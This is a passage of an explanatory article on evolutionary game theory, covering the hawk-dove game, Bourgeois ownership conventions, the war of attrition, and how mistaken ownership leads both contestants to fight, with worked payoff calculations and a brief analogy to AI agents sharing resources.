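# Mistaken Ownership and Escalated Fights: What Happens When Both Sides Believe They Are the Owner

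## How can ownership settle a contest without a fight?

In animal behaviour, a contest is an encounter between two individuals over something only one of them can keep, such as a territory, a mate or a web. Many contests end without a fight because the animal that arrives second (the intruder) leaves when it finds another already in possession (the owner). Biologists call this the prior-residence effect, and *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell, 2006) lists reports of it in animals from sea urchins to mammals. One explanation from game theory is that ownership is a convention, like a rule of the road, that spares both sides the cost of fighting. This works only if both sides agree on who the owner is. If an intruder mistakes itself for the owner, or if the two sides use different rules of ownership, both may fight as owners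 do. AI agents that share files, tasks or accounts could run into the same problem.

Hamadryas baboons give a clear case of an intruder that leaves at once. In this species, a single male keeps lasting possession of one or more females. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) describes an experiment in which the primatologist Hans Kummer put a male with a female he had never met and gave them 15 minutes to form a pair bond. Kummer then let in a second male, which had been able to watch the pair. The second male avoided any conflict, and the first kept the female. When Kummer later swapped the same two males' roles and used a different female, the male that arrived first again kept her.

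A difference in strength between the two males cannot explain both results, because the stronger one should have won both times. Order of arrival fits both results. One pair of males is not much evidence about baboons in general, but the swap raises the question of why an animal able to fight would give way merely because it came second.

### The hawk-dove game

The British biologists John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker studied the puzzle with a model contest now known as the hawk-dove game. Each contestant plays either Hawk or Dove. A Hawk escalates, and continues until the opponent retreats or one of the two is injured. A Dove only displays, and retreats if the opponent escalates. The winner gains V and an injured contestant loses C, both measured in Darwinian fitness, or expected offspring. V is the advantage of winning over losing, so for two birds that want the same territory, it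 is the difference between breeding there and breeding in whatever poorer place the loser finds.

With V = 4 and C = 10, the payoffs to the contestant on the left are:

| | Opponent plays Hawk | Opponent plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win (4) or be injured (−10), so the average payoff is −3. Two Doves settle the contest without injury, and each wins half the time.

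Neither option can take over a population for good. Among Doves, which get 2 from each other, a rare Hawk gets 4 and its descendants multiply. Among Hawks, which get −3 from each other, a rare Dove gets 0 and so does better. To find where such a population settles, biologists look for an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a strategy that, once common, no rare alternative can invade. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, trace the concept to a 1973 article by Maynard Smith and George Price, which they point out did not contain the hawk-dove game, although people often say it did.

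The formal definition has two parts. Write E(J, I) for the payoff to strategy J against an opponent that plays I. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, either

- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

While J is rare, nearly every opponent plays I, so the first comparison normally determines which strategy does better. If the strategies tie on that comparison, the result depends on the few encounters with J.

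In the hawk-dove game the ESS is a mixture. Suppose that everyone escalates with probability p. A contestant that escalates against this population earns −3p + 4(1 − p), and one that displays earns 2(1 − p). If either figure were larger, selection would shift the population towards that option, so at equilibrium they must be equal:

4 − 7p = 2 − 2p, which gives p = 0.4.

In general p = V/C, as long as V is smaller than C. Every strategy earns the same against this mixture, so its stability depends on the second part of the definition. Against a mutant that escalates with some other probability q, the common type earns 5(p − q)² more than the mutant earns against its own kind. This difference is always positive, so the mixture is stable. The payoffs are the same whether each animal escalates on 40 per cent of occasions or 40 per cent of the animals always escalate.

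The outcome is stable but wasteful. Both sides escalate in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of encounters, and the mean payoff is 1.2, compared with 2 if there were no fights. A population of Doves would earn 2, but the first Hawk to appear would exploit the Doves.

### What the roles change

Suppose every encounter involves one owner and one intruder, and each individual is in either role equally often. Ownership doesn't affect the value of the prize or anyone's chance of winning a fight. It only allows a strategy to play Hawk in one role and Dove in the other. Maynard Smith (1982), in *Asymmetric games*, uses the name Bourgeois for the strategy "escalate if you are the owner, give way if you are the intruder".

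Suppose that nearly everyone plays Bourgeois. A rare mutant that happens to be the owner meets an intruder that gives way. When the mutant is the intruder, it meets an owner that escalates. The payoffs follow from the hawk-dove table, and the last column agrees with the general formulas in Kohli and Haslam (2016), in *An Analysis of the Replicator Dynamics for an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game*:

| Strategy, in a Bourgeois population | Payoff as owner | Payoff as intruder | Mean |
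|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Always Dove | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always Hawk | 4 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Anti-Bourgeois | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |

Bourgeois does best against itself, so it is an ESS by the first part of the definition. An intruder that challenges an owner gets an average of (V − C)/2, which is −3 here, whereas one that leaves gets 0, so leaving is better exactly when V is below C. If the prize were worth 12 instead of 4, challenging would yield +1 on average and the convention would collapse into general fighting. Kohli and Haslam find the same boundary using replicator dynamics, equations in which a strategy spreads at a rate set by how far its payoff exceeds the population average.

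There are no fights in a Bourgeois population because each encounter has exactly one owner, and only the owner escalates. The intruder retreats because the owner would fight, not out of generosity or weakness. Since intruders retreat, the owner can safely be ready to fight.

Respect for ownership can also spread from a few individuals and displace the old mixture, in which contestants ignore ownership and escalate with probability 0.4. A Bourgeois mutant in that population earns 1.2 on average, like everyone else, because escalating and not escalating have equal average payoffs there. The mutants gain their advantage when they meet each other, because each then earns 2 on average, whereas a contestant that ignores roles earns only 0.8 against Bourgeois.

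This argument doesn't depend on what "owner" means. Swapping "owner" and "intruder" gives anti-Bourgeois, the strategy "give way if you are the owner, escalate if you are the intruder", and the same arithmetic supports it. It also yields no fights and a mean payoff of 2, and it is stable under the same condition, V below C. Kokko and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule: contestants could settle things just as well if whichever one faced the sun played Dove. The lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) repeat Maynard Smith's candidate for anti-Bourgeois in nature, the social spider *Oecobius civitas*, which lives in groups where each spider has its own web.

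Bourgeois and anti-Bourgeois individuals each earn 2 against their own kind and −0.5 against the other, so whichever convention is more common does better and spreads further. Economists would call each convention a correlated equilibrium, in which players tie their actions to an outside signal. *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (2018) gives the example of a coin toss, where one player is aggressive on heads and the other on tails. Ownership can serve as the signal instead. With these numbers, either convention raises the payoff per encounter from 1.2 to 2.

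### Contests of persistence

In some contests, two animals display at each other until one gives up, with no risk of injury. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, modelled this as a contest that the more persistent side wins, with both sides incurring a loss that grows with the time spent. Biologists now call the model the war of attrition. Each contestant has a limit, the largest loss it will accept before it leaves. If the limits are 3 and 1, the contest ends when each side has lost 1. With V = 4, the winner has a net gain of 3 and the loser a net loss of 1.

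No single limit can be an ESS. If everyone stopped at 1, a mutant that held on very slightly longer would win every time. Selection would therefore push the limit up, but once it passed V/2 the average contestant would be losing more than it gained, and a mutant that left immediately would do better with 0. What is stable is a spread of limits with the exponential density

p(x) = (1/V) e^(−x/V).

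A contestant follows this distribution if it has the same chance of giving up at every moment, however long it has already stayed. The mean limit is V, here 4. Since a contest ends at the lower of two limits, staying reduces each side's payoff by 2 on average, which cancels the average winnings of 2 and leaves an expected payoff of zero. Because V measures only the advantage of winning over losing, a payoff of zero means that the contestants do no better on average than if they had conceded at once.

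A role difference rescues this contest as well. Take the rule "if owner, persist up to M; if intruder, leave at once", where M is larger than V. Two followers of the rule never spend any time on a contest, and each earns V/2 = 2 on average. Let M be 5, and consider a mutant that ignores roles:

- If its limit m is below 5, it wins 4 without cost as owner, but as intruder it pays m and still loses. Its mean payoff is 2 − m/2.
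- If its limit is above 5, it wins in both roles, but as intruder it pays 5 for a prize worth 4. Its mean payoff is 1.5.

Both figures fall short of 2. The opposite rule, under which the intruder persists and the owner leaves at once, is stable for the same reason, and Maynard Smith expected whichever rule became established first to last indefinitely. Oddly, nobody ever spends M under either rule. The owner's willingness to hold out for 5 keeps the convention in place, but an observer would see only short encounters in a population that follows it.

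### Uncorrelated asymmetries

Maynard Smith and Parker call an asymmetry "uncorrelated" when it affects neither what the contestants stand to gain nor their chances in an escalated fight. The owner and intruder in the models above differ only in this way. Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that any real asymmetry is purely uncorrelated. Even in Kummer's experiment, they thought, the female might have been worth slightly more to the first male, which had already spent energy winning her over. They studied the pure case because, if a difference with no effect on payoffs or strength can settle a contest, the real differences between owners and intruders can't be dismissed as too small to matter. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, Maynard Smith (1989) wrote of this result that it is "almost as if animals could toss a coin to decide who is the winner".

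Strength and value matter in real contests, and Leimar and McNamara think they are probably the main reason owners tend to win.

Adding such differences to the models does not always remove the second convention. Suppose that one contestant is larger and wins an escalated fight with probability x, and that both can see which is larger. "The larger escalates, the smaller gives way" is an ESS whenever V is below C. The reverse rule is also an ESS if the larger animal would lose more than it gained from a fight on average, that is, if Vx is less than C(1 − x). With V = 4 and C = 10, this holds for any x below about 0.71. A contestant with a 70 per cent chance of victory would still lose 0.2 on average by fighting an opponent that was sure to fight back, so it would do better to leave.

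Maynard Smith and Parker called rules of this kind paradoxical and thought them unlikely in nature, partly because of how a convention has to start. They analyzed a war of attrition in which the prize is worth more to one side, starting with a population that ignores the difference. A mutant that persists only when it has more to gain can invade, but one that persists only when it has less to gain cannot, because it has to wait as long as usual for a smaller prize. The paradoxical rule would be stable if it were already common, but it could not spread from that starting point.

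### Certainty about roles

All of these results assume that the contestants make no mistakes about the cue. In 1982, Maynard Smith listed as a condition of his basic model that both contestants know for certain which role they occupy. He left uncertainty about roles to later chapters.

Maynard Smith and Parker had already warned in 1976 that escalated fights return when the condition fails. They argued that if two rams can compare their horns accurately, horn size can settle the contest even when it is a poor guide to who would win a fight. But if the rams misjudge the horns themselves, each may conclude that its own are larger, and both escalate. They also reported a long and damaging fight between two male butterflies that had each been occupying the same hilltop.

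Contestants can make the same kind of mistake about ownership. An intruder that believes it is the owner has made a role error. If it meets the real owner, the encounter is a double claim. Both contestants play Hawk because each believes it is the owner, and that is what Bourgeois tells an owner to do. Each contestant's expected payoff is then −3, whereas without the error the owner would get 4 and the intruder 0.

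## What happens to the convention when an intruder can mistake itself for the owner?

An owner may leave its site for a while, and another animal may find the site empty and settle there. When the owner returns, the newcomer has some reason to treat the site as its own. In *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014) give temporary absence as an example of how confusion over ownership arises in nature. The damage such errors do to the Bourgeois convention depends on how common they are and on how the value of the prize compares with the fitness lost in a fight.

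### Misreading a cue

Maynard Smith and Parker used the example of two rams comparing horns to distinguish a cue that contestants misread from one that merely poorly predicts who would win a fight. The convention is threatened only when contestants misread the cue.

They listed poor information about the cue as one of four circumstances in which to expect escalated fights. The others were a prize that is large compared with the harm from injury, contestants that do not differ in any way that could serve as a cue, and a population that is not at an ESS, perhaps because of recent hybridization or domestication.

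In a small model of the effect of poor information, half the population is large and half is small, and a large animal beats a small one with probability x. No animal knows its own size, but each judges whether its opponent is smaller than itself, equal or larger, and is right with probability P. Mistakes are never extreme, so no animal takes a larger opponent for a smaller one. A strategy gives the probability of escalating after each of the three judgements.

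Maynard Smith and Parker analysed a case where a third of all judgements are wrong (P = 2/3) and large animals always beat small ones (x = 1). The rule "escalate if the opponent looks smaller, give way if it looks larger" is then an ESS for any C between about 0.2V and 18V. Against an opponent that looks equal, the animal always escalates if C is below V, never escalates if C is above 8V/3, and escalates with probability (8V − 3C)/(5C) if C is between those values. This probability is 0.04 when V = 4 and C = 10.

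The convention therefore survives a good deal of misreading. With V = 4 and C = 10, the model even implies that errors reduce fighting, with both sides escalating in about 2 per cent of encounters instead of the 8 per cent expected if every judgement were right. Two animals of equal size that judge each other correctly have no cue to go by, so they fall back on the mixed strategy and both escalate in 16 per cent of their encounters. If one wrongly thinks the other is larger, it leaves, which prevents a possible fight. When injury is much more serious, at C = 40, errors instead raise the share of encounters that become fights from 0.5 to 1.4 per cent, because animals that knew they were equal would hardly ever have escalated. Maynard Smith and Parker's general statement that unreliable estimates make escalation more frequent thus holds in their model only for some values of C.

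The paper also considers a version in which large animals win only two-thirds of their fights against small ones. The ordinary rule remains stable over nearly the same range, but the paradoxical rule, under which the animal that thinks itself larger gives way, is now also stable once C is slightly more than twice V. If every judgement were correct, the threshold would be exactly twice V, so the errors barely change it. The paper is inconsistent about whether accurate information favours a paradoxical ESS. One passage lists precise information about the cue among the conditions that favour such an ESS, and another associates it with unreliable information.

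Errors about ownership are more harmful than errors about size. Each encounter has exactly one owner, so there are no ties for an error to break, and every role error in a Bourgeois population causes a fight.

### The hawk-dove game with role errors

The calculation below adds role errors to the hawk-dove game between an owner and an intruder. The owner always knows it is the owner. The intruder believes it is the owner with probability θ (the error rate) and otherwise knows it is the intruder. Contestants can act only on their beliefs, so a Bourgeois player now escalates if it believes it is the owner and gives way if it believes it is the intruder.

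In a Bourgeois population, the owner always escalates and the intruder escalates whenever it is mistaken. A share θ of encounters therefore become fights. One of the two contestants always gets V, and in a fight the other loses C, so the mean payoff is

(V − θC)/2.

With V = 4, C = 10 and θ = 0.1, the average payoff across both roles is 1.5, compared with 2 when nobody makes mistakes. The average payoff of real owners falls from 4 to 3.3, and that of intruders from 0 to −0.3.

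A contestant that believes it is the intruder should still follow the convention and leave if V is less than C, as in the game without errors. Owners never err in this model, so the contestant must be right, and it faces an owner that will fight. It would get (V − C)/2 by escalating and 0 by leaving.

The decision is harder for a contestant that believes it is the owner. For every real owner with this belief, there are on average θ mistaken intruders who share it. A real owner meets an opponent that escalates with probability θ, while a mistaken intruder is certain to meet one. The overall chance that a self-believed owner's opponent will escalate is therefore

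(θ + θ)/(1 + θ) = 2θ/(1 + θ).

At θ = 0.1 this is 18 per cent, nearly twice the error rate. The risk is split equally between meeting a mistaken intruder and being one.

If an opponent escalates with probability h, the hawk-dove table implies that escalating earns (V − hC)/2 more than displaying. Self-believed owners should therefore escalate only if V/C is greater than h. Bourgeois is an ESS when both conditions hold:

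2θ/(1 + θ) < V/C < 1.

Mistakes about ownership leave the upper limit unchanged but add a lower one. Without errors, an owner can be ready to fight for an almost worthless site because it never has to. When some intruders are mistaken, the owner sometimes has to fight, and a small prize does not justify the risk.

Errors have a different effect on anti-Bourgeois, the mirror-image rule under which owners give way. A mistaken intruder now gives way, as does the real owner it meets. Both display, each gets the prize half the time, and nobody is hurt. The mean payoff stays at V/2 however common the errors are. The convention nevertheless becomes easier to exploit. Only intruders that know their role escalate, so a self-believed owner meets an escalating opponent with probability (1 − θ)/(1 + θ), which falls as θ rises. Once that probability is low enough, self-believed owners do better by escalating.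 Anti-Bourgeois is therefore an ESS only if

V/C < (1 − θ)/(1 + θ).

The table gives both ranges for several error rates. Its last three columns show the outcome with V = 4 and C = 10 for a population that starts with Bourgeois.

| Error rate θ | Bourgeois is stable for V/C between | Anti-Bourgeois is stable for V/C below | Chance that a self-believed owner escalates | Share of encounters that become fights | Mean payoff |
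|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 and 1 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 and 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 and 1 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 and 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 1.1 |

With V/C = 0.4, Bourgeois survives an error rate (θ) of 0.1 but not 0.5. If everyone followed it at θ = 0.5, half of all encounters would be fights and the mean payoff would be −0.5. An animal that believed it was the owner would have a two-thirds chance of meeting an opponent that escalates. It would average −0.67 by escalating and +0.67 by displaying, so a mutant that never escalated could invade.

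Selection then reduces how often self-believed owners escalate, until escalating and displaying pay equally well. If they escalate with probability p, their opponents do so with probability 2θp/(1 + θ). At equilibrium this has to equal V/C, which gives

p = (1 + θ)V/(2θC).

At θ = 0.5, contestants that believe they are owners fight only 60 per cent of the time. Ownership still matters, because contestants that believe they are intruders always give way. A 60 per cent chance that the owner will fight is enough to deter them when V/C is 0.4.

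As errors become more common, the mean payoff falls and then rises. With these numbers, it is lowest, at 0.75, when θ is 0.25 and Bourgeois is on the verge of failing. At higher error rates, more and more of the contestants that believe they are owners back down, and the payoff recovers to 1.2 at θ = 1, when every intruder believes it is the owner and the belief carries no information.

A population that ignored ownership would also earn 1.2, so a Bourgeois population earns less than it would without the convention once θ exceeds 0.16. Selection still maintains the convention when θ is between 0.16 and 0.25, because any rare mutant would earn even less.

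### Can errors favour Bourgeois?

Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues found that when intruders sometimes believe themselves to be owners, this can broaden the conditions under which Bourgeois is an ESS in a single hawk-dove game. In the worked calculation above, by contrast, the range of V/C in which Bourgeois is stable only shrinks, for example from 0–1 to 0.18–1 at θ = 0.1.

Errors do create a range of V/C in which Bourgeois is stable and anti-Bourgeois is not. Without errors, both conventions are stable whenever V is below C, so no such range exists. At θ = 0.1 it runs from V/C = 0.82 to 1, and it is widest at θ = 1/3, where it runs from 0.5 to 1. If "broaden" refers to the conditions under which Bourgeois is the only stable convention, the two results agree. This is an inference from the worked game, and their result may rest on a different comparison or different payoffs.

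Even in this sense, errors favour Bourgeois only when the prize is worth more than half the cost of injury. At V/C = 0.8, anti-Bourgeois stops being stable once θ passes 0.11, while Bourgeois remains stable until 0.67. At V/C = 0.4, Bourgeois fails first, at 0.25, and anti-Bourgeois fails at 0.43. Between those two values of θ, only anti-Bourgeois is stable of the two rules.

The difference arises because an error under Bourgeois leads to a fight, which is especially damaging when injury is severe relative to the value of the prize. Under anti-Bourgeois, an intruder that makes an error passes up a site it could have taken without a fight. The more the site is worth, the more a mutant gains by taking it instead.

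#### The repeated game

Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues also studied a game in which animals search for sites, win them and lose them over many periods. At any time an animal is in one of four states, and the state it is in when the game ends determines its payoff:

- uninjured owner: 1
- injured owner: α, which is less than 1 because a site is worth less to an injured animal
- uninjured non-owner: 0
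- injured non-owner: 0

Everyone starts as an uninjured non-owner. In each period, an animal in that state finds a site with probability ε. If the site is empty, the animal becomes its owner. If the site has an owner, the newcomer attacks with probability

θv₁ + (1 − θ)v₂.

v₁ is the probability that a member of the population escalates when it believes it is the owner, and v₂ is the probability that it escalates when it believes it is the intruder. Here too, only intruders make mistakes, and the formula averages over the two beliefs an intruder might have. In a Bourgeois population v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0, so intruders attack with probability θ, as in the single game. In an anti-Bourgeois population they attack with probability 1 − θ.

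An owner under attack can surrender and go back to searching unharmed, or it can fight. It wins a fight with probability μ. The loser is always injured and can never search again, while the winner is injured with probability λ. An injured owner keeps its site only until the next attack, when it gives up. After each period the game continues with probability w.

This means V and C are no longer fixed numbers. How much an owner loses by surrendering depends on how easily it can find another site, which depends on the number of animals per site and how long the game is likely to last. Where empty sites are common, an owner that gives way may soon have another, while one that fights and loses ends with nothing.

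A population of Doves is never stable, because a mutant Hawk takes the first site it finds and never loses it. The Hawk's payoff is its chance of finding a site before the game ends, ε/(1 − w(1 − ε)), which is about 0.53 if ε = 0.1 and w = 0.9. A Dove does worse because it may have to go on searching when it finds an occupied site.

The model also requires an assumption about what happens when an intruder arrives and neither side attacks. In an "unintrusive" population, the owner keeps the site. In an "intrusive" one, each side has an equal chance of getting it, as when two Doves meet in the ordinary hawk-dove game.

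This choice about what an owner can expect if it does nothing can determine whether errors make Bourgeois unstable or do it little harm. Suppose the single game worked out above used the unintrusive rule. An owner facing an intruder that doesn't attack would then keep its site whether or not it was ready to fight, so readiness would matter only in a fight. With V below C and even odds of winning, a fight has a negative average payoff. Any error rate above zero would therefore make Bourgeois unstable, since animals that believe they are owners would do better by never escalating. The threshold for anti-Bourgeois would stay the same.

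Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues report that mistakes over ownership make it easier for Bourgeois to evolve in the repeated game as a whole. They revisited a model from Mesterton-Gibbons (1992), *Ecotypic variation in the asymmetric Hawk-Dove game*, in which Bourgeois could evolve only if owners were intrinsically more likely than intruders to win a fight. With mistakes, it can evolve without that advantage.

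#### Why is anti-Bourgeois so rare?

In the simplest game-theoretic model of ownership, anti-Bourgeois is as stable as Bourgeois, but it is very rare in nature. This has long been a problem for the theory, and it is also a problem when economists apply the model to people. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2021), which reports a laboratory experiment with the hawk-dove game, asks how a theory of property can rest on a model whose predictions conflict with how people understand property.

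Role errors looked like a possible explanation for why anti-Bourgeois is so rare. Another was "infinite regress", in which two anti-Bourgeois individuals who meet repeatedly keep swapping places, because the owner gives way, becomes the intruder, and then takes the site back. Mesterton-Gibbons has modeled both ideas with the biologist Tom Sherratt. In *Complex Games* (2017), an overview of this research, he writes that either one can help Bourgeois-like conventions to evolve, but that neither seems to fully explain the rarity of anti-Bourgeois. He and his colleagues had said the same about role errors in 2014.

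The worked game supports the same conclusion. At an error rate of 0.1, anti-Bourgeois is still stable for every V/C below 0.82. At V/C = 0.4, it fails only if more than two in five intruders mistake themselves for the owner. Errors also don't lower the average payoff of a population that follows it. If errors explain the absence of anti-Bourgeois, they must do so through something the single game omits, such as the time two displaying animals waste before one leaves.

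### Mixed strategies with and without errors

When Bourgeois fails in the worked game, a mixed strategy replaces it, in which contestants that believe they are the owner sometimes escalate and sometimes do not. A mixed strategy cannot be an ESS if contestants know their roles and can make their behaviour depend on them, as the German economist Reinhard Selten proved in *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1978), a working paper that a journal published in 1980.

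Geritz (2011) gives a short proof in lecture notes. Suppose members of a population randomize between several options when they are intruders. Those options must have the same average payoff, or intruders would all choose the better one. A mutant that always chooses one of those options as intruder, and behaves normally as owner, would therefore get the same average payoff against the common type as everyone else does.

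For the common type to be an ESS, it would then have to do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself. But a mutant intruder always faces an owner, and mutant owners behave like any other owner. The mutant never meets its own unusual behaviour and so is never at a disadvantage because of it, which means selection does not return the population to the original mixture. An ESS in such a game must therefore be a strict equilibrium, in which anyone who departs from the common strategy immediately does worse, and a strict equilibrium cannot involve randomizing.

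The old hawk-dove mixture can be invaded by a mutant that treats the two roles differently. Suppose that everyone escalates 40 per cent of the time in both roles, and that a mutant escalates 50 per cent of the time as owner and 30 per cent as intruder. The mutant does as well as everyone else against the common type. But when two mutants meet, they fight in 15 per cent of encounters instead of 16, and each earns 1.25 on average. The common type earns only 1.2 against the mutant, so the mutants spread.

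*Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* shows that, in Selten's model, the patterns of behaviour an ESS can produce are exactly the strict and symmetric correlated equilibria of the underlying game. A correlated equilibrium is strict if anyone who ignored the outside signal would do worse. The signal may sometimes lead both sides to escalate. Bourgeois with a low error rate is such an equilibrium if the belief "I am the owner" counts as the signal. Acting on that belief stops being advantageous at the lower threshold, 2θ/(1 + θ).

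The proof fails when roles are uncertain, because it relies on the two contestants never being in the same position. In a double claim, the real owner and the mistaken intruder both believe they are the owner, so they follow the same part of their strategy. At θ = 0.5, self-believed owners escalate with probability 0.6. Mutants that raised this to 0.7 would fight more often when they met each other in a double claim. A mutant would earn 0.025 less per encounter against its own kind than the common type earns against it, which is enough to make the mixture an ESS.

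Selten later used mistakes to modify the definition of an ESS. The original definition is awkward in games with many steps, because a mutant that differs from the common type only in situations that never arise earns the same as everyone else. In *Evolutionary stability in extensive two-person games* he introduced the "limit ESS", which he obtained from a series of games in which players make mistakes with small probabilities. These mistakes ensure that otherwise unused parts of a strategy sometimes matter. He applied the idea to a model of animal contests over many periods, with both ritual and escalated fights.

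#### Binmore and Samuelson's reconciliation

Selten's theorem also seemed to conflict with an earlier result by the economist John Harsanyi, who had argued in 1973 that mixed equilibria need not involve any randomizing. Suppose the prize is worth slightly more to some contestants than to others, perhaps because they are hungrier, and each knows only what the prize is worth to itself. The hungriest 40 per cent might always escalate and the rest always display. Each contestant then has a definite reason for its choice, but its opponent doesn't know how hungry it is and so still faces a 40 per cent chance of escalation. Harsanyi's argument implies that every mixed equilibrium is close to a strict equilibrium of a game with slightly varied payoffs, and strict equilibria are evolutionarily stable.

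Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Evolution and mixed strategies*, reconciled the two results by asking how hard these near-mixed equilibria are to invade. A strategy's invasion barrier is the share of the population that mutants must reach before they do better than the common type. A strategy with a very low barrier can be an ESS and still disappear, because a handful of mutants arriving together can displace it. They found that near-mixed equilibria have high barriers, and so are likely to persist, when variation in payoffs is relatively important and role identification is relatively noisy. When roles are clear and payoffs hardly vary, the barriers are low and Selten's result is the better guide.

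A rough calculation with the hawk-dove numbers shows why noise has this effect. The mutant discussed earlier escalates 50 per cent of the time when it believes it is the owner and 30 per cent of the time when it believes it is the intruder. If roles are clear, it earns 0.05 more against its own kind than the common type earns against it. With an error rate of θ, this advantage shrinks to 0.05(1 − 2θ), because some encounters between mutants are now double claims, in which both are more likely to escalate.

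Suppose also that payoffs vary as in Harsanyi's argument, and that the mutant loses 0.01 per encounter by acting against its own interests when it departs from the common pattern. It then spreads only if the share of mutants in the population, multiplied by their advantage, is more than 0.01. Mutants therefore have to make up 20 per cent of the population when there are no role errors, and half of it at θ = 0.3. If payoffs varied so little that the mutant lost only 0.001, the required share without role errors would be 2 per cent.

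## How long should a fight last when both sides believe they are the owner?

The hawk-dove game cannot predict how long a double claim will last, because losing a fight lowers a player's payoff by a fixed amount C. The war of attrition can, because each player's losses grow as the fight goes on. Under the rule "if owner, persist up to M; if intruder, leave at once", M is the owner's reserve strategy, meaning how long or how hard it would fight if the other side did not give way. In a double claim both sides act as owners, so the length of the fight depends on this reserve.

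### The reserve strategy

If nobody makes mistakes about ownership, owners never use their reserve. With V = 10, an owner prepared to lose 12 and an owner prepared to lose 50 both gain 10 and lose nothing, because every intruder leaves at once. Parker and Rubenstein (1981), in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, pointed out that the reserve can then drift, changing at random from one generation to the next.

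Drift can undermine the convention of respecting ownership. If the usual reserve fell to 6, a mutant intruder that stayed would lose 6 and gain a site worth 10. The convention is therefore stable only if the reserve is damaging enough to make staying unprofitable, but nothing in an error-free population keeps it at that level.

*Evolution and the Theory of Games* proves that an ESS must be a strict equilibrium when both sides know their roles, which leads to the same difficulty. An owner that changes its reserve from 12 to 50 does no worse, so the rule with a reserve of exactly 12 is not a strict equilibrium.

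Occasional fights let selection act on the reserve. Parker and Rubenstein considered fights caused by mutants that break the convention and by animals that mistake their role. In either case, an owner sometimes meets an opponent that stays, and the owner's payoff then depends on how long it persists.

They were mainly interested in contests where the two sides differ both in fighting ability and in how much they value the resource. Their rule is to fight if you judge yourself to be in role A and retreat if you judge yourself to be in role B, where role A is defined by

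V_A/K_A > V_B/K_B.

V_A and V_B are the values of the resource to the contestants in roles A and B, and K_A and K_B are the rates at which those contestants incur costs as they fight. V/K is therefore how long a contestant could fight before its costs equalled the value of the resource.

The owner is not always in role A. For example, a site might be worth 12 units of fitness to its owner and 8 to an intruder, while the owner loses 3 units per minute of fighting and the intruder only 1. The owner would lose as much as the site is worth to it in 4 minutes, and the intruder would in 8, so the intruder is in role A and the owner should retreat. Parker and Rubenstein found that this rule is the only ESS when rare mistakes keep the reserve under selection.

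They also described conditions in which animals might follow ownership instead. If the two roles are fairly similar and owners are more often in role A than in role B, an "owner wins" convention can persist as long as individuals cannot tell when they would benefit from breaking it. Selection for better judgement is weak when the roles are similar, since a mistake then does little harm. It becomes stronger as the animals' ability to judge improves.

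### A double claim between equals

The following calculation assumes that ownership affects neither value nor costs. As in the hawk-dove game with role errors, owners always know their role, and each intruder believes it is the owner with probability θ. Contestants that believe they are intruders leave at once. Costs are in units of fitness, and both sides incur them at the same rate.

A contestant that believes it is the owner usually sees its opponent leave immediately. If the opponent stays, it must also believe it is the owner. Neither side can then use its role to decide who should leave, so the fight becomes a symmetric war of attrition.

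The stable outcome is therefore the exponential distribution of limits, with mean V, that Maynard Smith found for contests without roles. Each side loses V/2 on average by fighting, and the expected net gain is zero.

With V = 10, each side loses 5 on average in a double claim. Half of these fights end before either side has lost 3.5, but in about one in seven each side loses more than the prize is worth, and in about one in 55 each side loses more than 20. The model therefore predicts a few very long fights even when everyone follows the evolutionarily stable strategy.

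The error rate does not affect this spread, because a contestant's limit matters only in encounters where its opponent stays. Rarer errors make double claims less frequent without shortening the fights that result.

The mean payoff for the whole population is (1 − θ)V/2. If 5 per cent of encounters are double claims and V = 10, it is

0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 0 = 4.75,

compared with 5 if nobody makes mistakes. If 1 per cent are double claims, the mean payoff is 4.95, but each fight still costs both sides 5 on average.

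The result is much worse if everyone keeps a fixed reserve above V. If the reserve is 12, both contestants in a double claim persist until they have lost 12, and chance decides who gets the prize. The winner ends up 2 worse off and the loser 12 worse off, an average loss of 7. If 5 per cent of contests are double claims, the population's mean payoff falls to 4.4.

Selection would not preserve a fixed reserve of 12 once double claims occurred, because no single limit is evolutionarily stable in a symmetric war of attrition. When opponents' limits follow the exponential spread, every limit does equally well on average.

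It also removes the penalty for breaking the convention. Suppose an intruder knows it is the intruder but stays anyway. The owner's limit has a mean of 10, so an intruder that waits for the owner to give up loses 10 on average in the fight and wins a site worth 10. Its expected net gain is zero, the same as if it left at once or stayed for a while and then gave up.

Intruders that stay lose nothing, but they reduce owners' payoffs. Selection would not stop more intruders from staying, and the population's mean payoff could then drift from 4.75 towards zero, the payoff without any convention. When the prize has exactly the same value to both sides, errors prevent drift in owners' reserves but not in intruders' behaviour.

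### Differences in value

This indifference disappears when the site is worth different amounts to an owner and an intruder. Suppose it is worth 12 to a real owner, perhaps because the owner has already learned where to find food there, and 8 to an intruder.

Without errors, either convention could be stable if the reserve were large enough. "Owner stays, intruder leaves" is stable only if owners have a reserve above 8, since an intruder would otherwise gain by staying. "Intruder stays, owner leaves" is stable only if intruders have a reserve above 12.

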